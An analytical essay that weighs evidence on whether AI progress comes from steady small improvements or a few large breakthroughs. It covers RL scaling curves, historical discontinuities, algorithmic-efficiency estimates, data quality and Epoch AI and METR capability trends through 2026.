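R is the model's success rate after compute C, R₀ is its starting rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. A and B have different meanings in the pretraining formula. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It would solve 40% of the problems at 10,000 hours, 47% at 20,000, 52% at 40,000 and 56% at 80,000.

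In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the model's progress up to 100,000. Their training recipe combined existing methods and contained no major invention, but some details mattered a surprising amount. In an early version, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. However, removing this fix from the finished recipe made little difference to the smaller of their two models, so the benefits of small improvements can overlap.

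Later results have been less consistent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics and average scores, but coding and planning were more erratic. One model kept improving roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute while the other began to level off, a difference barely visible in the early data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that reliably estimating the ceiling requires a very long run, although a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would perform after reinforcement learning.

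Some results suggest that the gains can continue for a long time. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce steady gains against the logarithm of compute over many thousands of steps. For agents, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that three kinds of training data ranked in the same order of usefulness in all 21 settings, with more varied environments helping most, but the exact rates differed between settings. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single straight-line law that held throughout training in the video game Craftax.

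Reinforcement learning is therefore fairly predictable within a run, at least over a doubling of compute, though pretraining laws have held over a much wider range. The curves also start from a particular model, and Interconnects' *How to scale RL* judges them far less useful than pretraining laws for this kind of planning. Their S-shape also partly supports the wave view, which predicts that each method will reach a ceiling. The question is whether more fixes like the arithmetic one can keep raising that ceiling.

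### How often did past technologies jump?

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, which it called discontinuities, and measured their size in years of progress at the previous rate. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counted anything above 10 years as a discontinuity and anything above 100 as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

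Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 or 38 trends (the write-up gives both numbers). Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities. Six of them were:

| Event | Previous record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure 13 metres tall | 62.5 metres |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Over a week to send a short message | Hours |
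| Paris Gun, 1918 | Shell about 1 mile high | 25 miles |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive about twice as powerful as TNT | About 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, late 1950s | About 14 hours from Moscow to New York | About 24 minutes |
| New ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Worked up to about 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

Another five events caused robust discontinuities equal to 10 to 100 years of progress, and 48 more caused smaller or less certain ones. About a third of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity, but these discontinuities accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

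AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined trends that the researchers thought might contain large jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and pursued those with usable data. A typical technology therefore probably has fewer large jumps than the ones they studied.

Several famous inventions were less abrupt than their reputations suggest. Cotton gins were improving quickly before Eli Whitney built his. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out.

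AlexNet was only about three years ahead of the trend in ImageNet error rates, but that result reflects the measure more than AlexNet itself. The contest's winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and about 16% in 2012, when AlexNet won. On a straight line through the first two results, AlexNet would have needed an error rate below zero to be ten years early. The time horizon has the opposite problem because it grows so quickly. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a model ten years ahead would have a horizon about ten billion times longer than the trend predicts. A model one year ahead would have a horizon about ten times longer, which could matter a great deal but wouldn't count as a discontinuity in the survey.

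Grace also noticed that discontinuities often came with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick observation rather than a careful test. If it holds, a discontinuity is a reason to expect the growth rate to change, and the old rate would be a poor guide to what follows.

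### Hanson's case against lumpiness

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that innovation is mostly not "lumpy", meaning that little of its value comes from a few large advances. As part of his evidence, he describes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a study that divided each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year. The resulting distribution was nearly the same in most fields. Hanson expects AI to follow the same pattern, but he offered to change his mind if citations to recent AI papers were unusually concentrated in a few of them.

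In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He also argued that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which spreads its effect over time.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. The program learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed programs that had. Hanson compared this to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change our estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

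The locomotive data are better evidence than the citation data because they measure performance. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the citation curves may look alike because academics write nearly all the papers, and that companies keep their most valuable research secret. This objection is stronger now that leading AI labs publish little about their training methods. Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely.

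In the same 2019 interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. That looks far too long now that AI systems prove major open conjectures and complete week-long software tasks. But his mistake was about speed. Small improvements can come quickly, so someone who accepts everything he wrote about lumpiness can still expect very powerful AI soon.

### Uneven skills beneath a smooth average

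Pretraining loss averages over every kind of text, so a large change in one skill may hardly affect it. Suppose 2% of tokens require arithmetic, and a model's typical probability for the right answer on those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on them falls by 2.2, but the overall loss falls by only 0.04.

Reinforcement learning can be uneven too. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

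Supporters of steady refinement can answer that most valuable work requires many skills, so sudden gains in a few of them average out. Researchers also dispute how many skills appear suddenly. This averaging argument is reasonable for whole jobs, but less reassuring for a dangerous ability that depends on one or two skills.

### The rising price of a straight line

A trend may be steady only because spending is growing rapidly. Under the pretraining formula, halving the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times as much compute. At the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Genewein and colleagues report, this takes a little over three years. If growth slowed to 50% a year, it would take more than eleven. Fast growth can't last indefinitely. A lab that spent $1 billion on a training run and tripled its spending every year would be spending $59 trillion after ten years, about half the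 world's annual economic output.

Reinforcement learning may take even more compute to scale. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate the compute needed to raise a model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80%. Letting the model think longer required about 100 times the compute per answer, while more reinforcement learning required about 10,000 times the training compute. Labs could manage such increases at first because they started with so little of this training. In November 2025, Ord expected room for perhaps another tenfold or hundredfold increase before the easy gains ended.

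Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that Ord had little data, that reinforcement learning had probably become more efficient since the models he studied, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A year after Ord wrote, time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, so the limit he described had not yet slowed overall progress. This doesn't refute him, because he expected gains from longer thinking to continue and allowed for some further growth in training.

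Experience curves also depend on exponential growth, since each doubling of production takes twice as many units as the last. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry they studied, often for decades. AI is like these industries in depending on growing investment, but its investment is growing unusually fast. Econlib's *Learning the bitter lesson in 2026* compares the current effort to the Manhattan Project.

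### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for the steady view. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The bomb raised that to several thousand times. Grace lists several features that may explain the jump: the energy source was newly discovered, the project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, a bomb was already worth a huge effort by the time physicists realised it was possible, and a nuclear explosion can't happen below a critical mass of material.

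Hanson accepts that nuclear weapons were a "lump", a large and sudden advance, but says such cases are rare. The bomb also required many small advances in physics and engineering. But as a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out, those advances produced no nuclear yield until they were combined, and then the yield went from zero to about 22 kilotons. Steady work can therefore lead to a sudden result when the other parts aren't useful until the last one is in place.

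Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold, without any new physics. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years before 1919, but they didn't shorten the record time across the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who had tracked how far aircraft could fly could have seen that jump coming, which is part of why Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects weaker versions of a transformative AI to appear first.

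Finally, one could reply that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, so progress per dollar may not have jumped. This is a fair point about economics, but a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

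## Did a few large ideas or many small ones drive efficiency?

Better training methods let a lab reach the same performance with less compute. If most of the savings came from many small improvements, that supports steady refinement, and if most came from two or three ideas, that supports waves. Researchers have tried to measure the savings directly, mostly in pretraining, where many of the methods are public.

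Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements that let them get more from the same compute, often about 1.2 times as much, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. If the savings multiply, it takes about 13 of the 1.2-times improvements to match one 10-times improvement. So the answer depends on how many improvements of each size there are, and on whether small savings do multiply when a lab combines them.

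### The 22,000-fold estimate

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOPs and the new one needs 2 × 10^19, the gain is 5.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, then fitted a version of Hoffmann's pretraining formula in which models use parameters and data more efficiently by a constant percentage each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, while actual compute grew about a million-fold.

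Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, though people often repeat it as a measurement. Their data contained no gain as large as 10,000. Their formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Ho has since acknowledged in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is false, and that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

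A formula that assumes constant yearly progress can't show much about individual ideas. Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer and estimated its gain at 9.6 times, or 23% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This may understate the transformer's share, because their formula barely allowed its advantage to grow with scale, and later experiments suggest that it grew enormously. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for steady refinement, even though it leaves about three-quarters of the gain to everything else.

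### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models themselves instead of relying on published scores. They began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which meant replacing one part of the model with an older version and measuring how much worse the model performed.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
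|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies | 1.17 |
| Newer way of marking the order of words | 1.44 |
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| Newer schedule for the size of those adjustments | under 1.05 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and their combined effect is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four modern parts replaced by older ones. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. When they included the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

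They give the example of a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Replacing one part at a time with an older version therefore exaggerates how much each newer part contributed. This is a problem for anyone who multiplies the gains reported in dozens of papers and concludes that small improvements explain everything.

Some improvements were too hard to test on such a small model. Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures for these from other research: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

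### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing factor could come from scale-dependent innovations, which are methods whose compute-equivalent gain changes, and usually grows, with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. It was the standard design for language models before the transformer.

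For each design they fitted the loss to the compute C:

loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

As in Hoffmann's formula, the constant (here 1.9) is the floor, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. A and α were 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM, 74.9 and 0.089 for the retro transformer, and 86.2 and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers have almost the same α, so their relative efficiency changes little with scale. The LSTM's α is clearly lower, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

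To match the retro transformer's loss, the LSTM needs about 0.000077 × C^0.328 times as much compute, where C is the transformer's compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | Compute the LSTM needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 times as much |
| 10^18 | 62 times |
| 10^20 | 280 times |
| 10^22 | 1,300 times |

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in Kaplan's scaling laws. Under those laws, most extra compute goes into bigger models, while under Hoffmann's rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, model size and data grow about equally. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, which Gundlach and colleagues use as a typical budget for 2023, Kaplan's rule calls for training a model with 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens. Hoffmann's calls for about 6 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, and by his formula this takes 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss. The two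 rules give similar results for much smaller models, so the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became large.

Gundlach and colleagues combined the individual efficiency gains for the 2023 budget. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Source of gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
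| Switch to Hoffmann's rule | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The rest comes mostly from mixture-of-experts, which contributes a factor of 2. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, has said the team doesn't claim that better data must explain the difference.

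### Fast progress or none, depending on the baseline

If one method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and never improves it, but multiplies its training compute by 4.1 every year, the historical average that Gundlach and colleagues use. They calculate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2. The table starts from an invented gain of 100 over the LSTM.

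| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct, although nobody in this example invents anything after year 0. A researcher who compared each year's model with the LSTM would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the lab was only buying more compute, which increased the gain from an old idea.

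This weakens one of the better arguments for steady refinement. Efficiency seemed to improve at a regular pace, which fits a constant supply of small inventions, but steadily growing compute budgets could have produced the same regularity from a single invention, the transformer, in 2017. On Gundlach and colleagues' fit, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as long as compute does, so it isn't quite the wave that S-curve theorists describe either, which would level off.

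A recent model is a more useful baseline for forecasting, because no lab is going to return to LSTMs. Against that baseline, the gains from new pretraining methods since 2017 are much smaller than the figure of 22,000 suggests.

### How fragile is the 3,360?

The experiments behind this argument were small, with no model above 30 million parameters and final runs that took three days on eight chips. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOPs, so the figure for 2023 comes from extending the fitted line by about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction. Even with the curves fixed to agree at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

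The same two changes made up most of the gain in each of these tests, so their large share of the gain is better established than its total size. That share still depends on the LSTM being a fair baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many labs followed Kaplan's rule.

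Other research supports the general pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a larger model, with about 165 million parameters, in which three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. The research Josephson's team reviewed put the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. The team didn't test the transformer at several scales themselves, so this only partly confirms the result.

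Mixture-of-experts may be a third large idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that estimate its efficiency gain as 7 times at 10^22 FLOPs, or 20 times at 10^20, and growing with compute. Replacing the 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' sum with 7 raises the total to nearly 12,000 and lowers the transformer's share from 72% to about 63%. Progress would still be concentrated in a few ideas, but there would be three instead of two.

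Supporters of steady refinement can object that Gundlach and colleagues tested too few small ideas. An online reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, counts six tested innovations, compared with more than 40 that the field has produced. Forty improvements of 10% each would raise efficiency about 45-fold if they multiplied fully, but the ablations suggest that they wouldn't. Many of the 40 also came after mid-2023, when Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends, so the objection is more persuasive for the years since then.

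### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same data, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. In September 2026 another team published an experiment that varied both the data and the training recipe, meaning the model's design and training method. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose a public recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from a collection of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. The team trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

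At 10^19 FLOPs, better data was worth 12.0 times the compute and better recipes 3.7 times. (The 3.7 figure matches the gain from Hoffmann's rule only by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the improvement. When the team changed both at once, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, compared with the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. So although the team found the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, their compute savings didn't fully multiply, much as in the ablations.

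The team warned that the result might not hold for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from a dataset without junk. A large one can tolerate the junk and may learn more from a bigger, messier dataset. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Many improvements to training recipes are meant to keep very large runs from failing, so they don't help small runs that would have worked anyway.

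Training data probably explains a large part of why Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, which has nearly the same design. AI companies have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models to teach particular skills. Epoch AI notes that these companies also spend billions of dollars on data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, reported more than $1 billion in revenue.

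Some of this improvement may be narrower than it looks. Training data aimed at mathematics and multiple-choice questions could raise benchmark scores more than it improves performance on other tasks, just as practising exam questions helps a student more in the exam than elsewhere.

Improvements in data are the strongest evidence here for steady refinement. Filtering, rewriting and gathering text are separate jobs that thousands of people can keep improving without relying on a single famous invention. But most of the datasets in the September experiment were selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. It is not yet known whether text written by AI can remove that limit.

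### What counts as "algorithmic progress"?

Researchers have often used "algorithmic progress" for any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Byrnes argues that the term combines five different things. The first, which is what most people imagine, is improvement to the core learning method. He guesses that this has produced less than a tenfold gain since the transformer, or about 30% a year. The second is a group of improvements that let models handle much longer documents. The third is tuning software to particular chips, which is limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. The fourth is better data. The fifth is a set of changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training on human preferences, reasoning, or the use of images and tools.

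Byrnes tests this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them, and he says he is no expert in training language models. Still, the example shows how a fall in cost that looks like one trend could have several unrelated causes.

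His breakdown also suggests that Amodei's improvements may partly count the same progress twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, then writes better software because the chips spend too much time waiting for one another. The lab might call the software a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at full efficiency shouldn't count that gain again.

### What was reasoning training worth?

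All these estimates leave out most of what changed when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that change as a compute-equivalent gain. It fits an S-curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then finds the point on the curve that matches a reasoning model's score. On a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pretraining compute. Results for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

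Training compute grows fourfold a year, so a lab would need about 20 months to match this tenfold gain through scale. The gain also took little extra training compute, since Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models used less than 20% more than the models they were built from.

However, the estimate doesn't count the extra computation that reasoning models use each time they answer. With extended thinking switched on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. Epoch AI attributes about half the gain to training and half to the longer thinking, which would make each worth a factor of roughly three. The gain also varied by task, with mathematics improving far more than creative writing and about a tenth of the benchmarks showing essentially no improvement.

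Reasoning therefore looks more like a large idea than a small refinement, at least for problems with checkable answers. Its benefit may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds, so it would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. Forethought considers this dependence likely but knows of no experiment that has measured how the gain changes with compute.

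### Reconciling the results

The September experiment and Gundlach and colleagues' paper seem to disagree about what mattered most because they measured different things. The experiment began in 2019, after the switch to transformers, so it left out the largest gain in the paper. It also used the best model size for each recipe and budget, which removed the gain from Hoffmann's rule. Both found that newer recipes otherwise helped only modestly.

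They also measured progress differently. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, and training on more useful text does little to improve that result. Better data could raise the benchmark scores, especially if it resembled the test. So a few ideas could have produced most of the gain in predicting text since the LSTM, while better data could have produced most of the recent gain in small models' test scores.

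Neither better data nor scale-dependent methods explain all of the progress. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little, which fits better data more easily than a scale-dependent method. But it doubts that data alone can explain the very fast progress that some studies find even after excluding models trained on the output of larger ones. Including the stages after pretraining, it roughly guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

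More published scores probably won't settle the matter. In their later paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues couldn't test for scale-dependence because too few of their starting models covered a wide enough range of compute. Researchers still need a larger experiment that combines the two experiments. They would train LSTMs, early transformers and current designs on both old and new datasets, at several budgets from about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs. They would tune each design with equal care and score it on fixed text and new practical tasks. They would also give some of the models the same reasoning training to see whether the gain from it grows with scale too.

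Such an experiment could prove either side wrong. According to Gundlach and colleagues' fit, an LSTM trained with 10^21 FLOPs should do no better than an early transformer trained with about 8 × 10^18. If the LSTM did much better, the transformer would account for less of past progress, leaving more for small improvements to explain. If the gain from newer datasets faded between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOPs, the case that data drove efficiency would weaken for the models that matter most.

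A large lab could manage the computation. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 7,000 hours for a run of 10^22 FLOPs, less than 2% of the chip time that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. The full set would need many runs, and LSTMs would take longer because they can't process a passage all at once. Epoch AI suggests that some AI researchers may already have good answers to these questions, but if so they haven't published them.

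## Do capability trends run straight, jump or bend?

Efficiency experiments isolate the effect of one method at a time, whereas a chart of the best model at each date shows the combined effect of every method, including those that labs keep secret. The rival views imply different shapes for this chart.

If thousands of small improvements drive progress, ECI points and the logarithm of the time horizon should each rise in a nearly straight line. The slope should change only when labs change how fast they spend or hire. If separate breakthroughs drive progress, the line should climb steeply after each one and then flatten, and one model should sometimes lead for a long time. Overlapping waves would also produce a nearly straight line, but it would bend upwards when a new method was stronger than the last, and downwards when no new method arrived in time.

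### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI found an upward bend in its own index, the ECI. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year after that. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling of the time horizon, this would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 7.5 months to 3.9. METR's data show a fairly similar speed-up. METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but 89 days from 2024 onwards.

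April 2024 is a puzzling date, because o1-preview didn't appear until September. A small jump in September could explain the gap, because a line with a single corner can't jump and may fit one by turning earlier. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by about 3 points, and then rose by 15.5 points a year. Traced backwards, the later line approaches the earlier one by 7.5 points a year, so the two would meet about five months before September. Alternatively, progress may have sped up in the spring, before any reasoning model was public.

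A jump of 3 points would equal about five months of progress at the old pace, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The steeper slope matters far more, because within two years it adds 15 points more than the old pace would have. On these figures, 2024 brought a large trend break and at most a small jump.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the bend more carefully by checking which kind of curve best predicted later models' results. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas below, t is time in years and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

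| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one corner | The pace changes once, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
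| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

Since the study used the logarithm of the time horizon, the exponential curve there means growth in hours that is faster than exponential.

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how far the curve missed later ones, added the next model to the early group, and repeated. Suppose a new record comes every three months and the scores are 100, 104, 108, 116 and 124. A straight line through the first three predicts 112 and 116 for the next two, 4 and 8 points too low. Refitted with the fourth score included, the line predicts 120 for the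 fifth, still 4 points too low. A curve that allowed for the faster pace would do better. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in a score for every day between record-setting models. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which trend fit best, and its main conclusions held up.

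On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend line and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The winning curve had an advantage because its formula includes whether each model is a reasoning model, while the other seven use only the date. Epoch AI also chose to try it after reasoning models had arrived. Cross-validation guards against fitting noise, but not against choosing the form of the curve with hindsight. The split also doesn't prove that reasoning training caused the faster pace. Few non-reasoning models set records after o1-preview, and labs were putting much of their effort into reasoning models, so comparing the two groups is close to comparing models from before and after o1-preview.

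Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Similarly, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four statistical models fit METR's data equally well and gave similar results for the past but very different forecasts. The evidence that the pace increased is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the shape of growth since then.

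### Why mathematics and programming?

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming. Labs have made a particular effort to improve models at both, and reinforcement learning suits these subjects because a computer can check the answers. It can run a program's tests thousands of times an hour, but judging whether a research direction was a good choice can take months, and experts may still disagree.

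Automatic checking also makes a task convenient for a benchmark, so researchers most often measure the abilities that are easiest to train. An average over benchmarks will therefore probably show more acceleration than an average over all useful work.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can check WeirdML's answers too. Epoch AI suggests that the difference comes from WeirdML's test conditions. Models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and labs have not focused their training on that setup. If so, some of the acceleration elsewhere came from models learning to use tools and correct mistakes over many attempts. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real bend could have gone unnoticed.

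### Has the faster pace lasted?

If reasoning had caused only a one-time jump, progress should then have returned to its earlier pace. Some observers expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up so easily.

Epoch AI's ECI sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 points. By the end of October 2026, the best score would have reached 160 at the old rate of 8 points a year, or 169 at the faster rate of 15.5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. OpenAI had Astra by October, so the index had risen by at least 13 points a year since GPT-5, a little below the faster rate but well above the old one. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

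METR's update of 20 November 2026 supports the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. An increase to 27 hours over the next 21 months requires about 4.8 doublings, which average at most 4.4 months each. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but a return to doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about eight hours.

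The new rate is no faster than the 89 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2024. Public models therefore show little sign of a second bend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that public models' scores could reflect a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. But Mowshowitz argues that this can't be the explanation, because Anthropic's unreleased models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025.

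The faster pace has lasted more than two years without a plateau, which fits overlapping waves better than separate ones. Steady refinement could also explain it if labs began putting more money and people into improving their models. A chart of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Weaker results where judgement matters

METR's new tests also included work without a clear right answer, such as designing AI evaluations. On this work, the best models had only reached the borderline of METR's standard. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, Newsroom America reports. A "borderline" rating doesn't show how much a model has improved, and expert judges are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of attempts.

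Results on real work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

Naam argues that AI capability on real work starts from a lower level than on benchmarks and also grows more slowly. He calculates that benchmark trends implied the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

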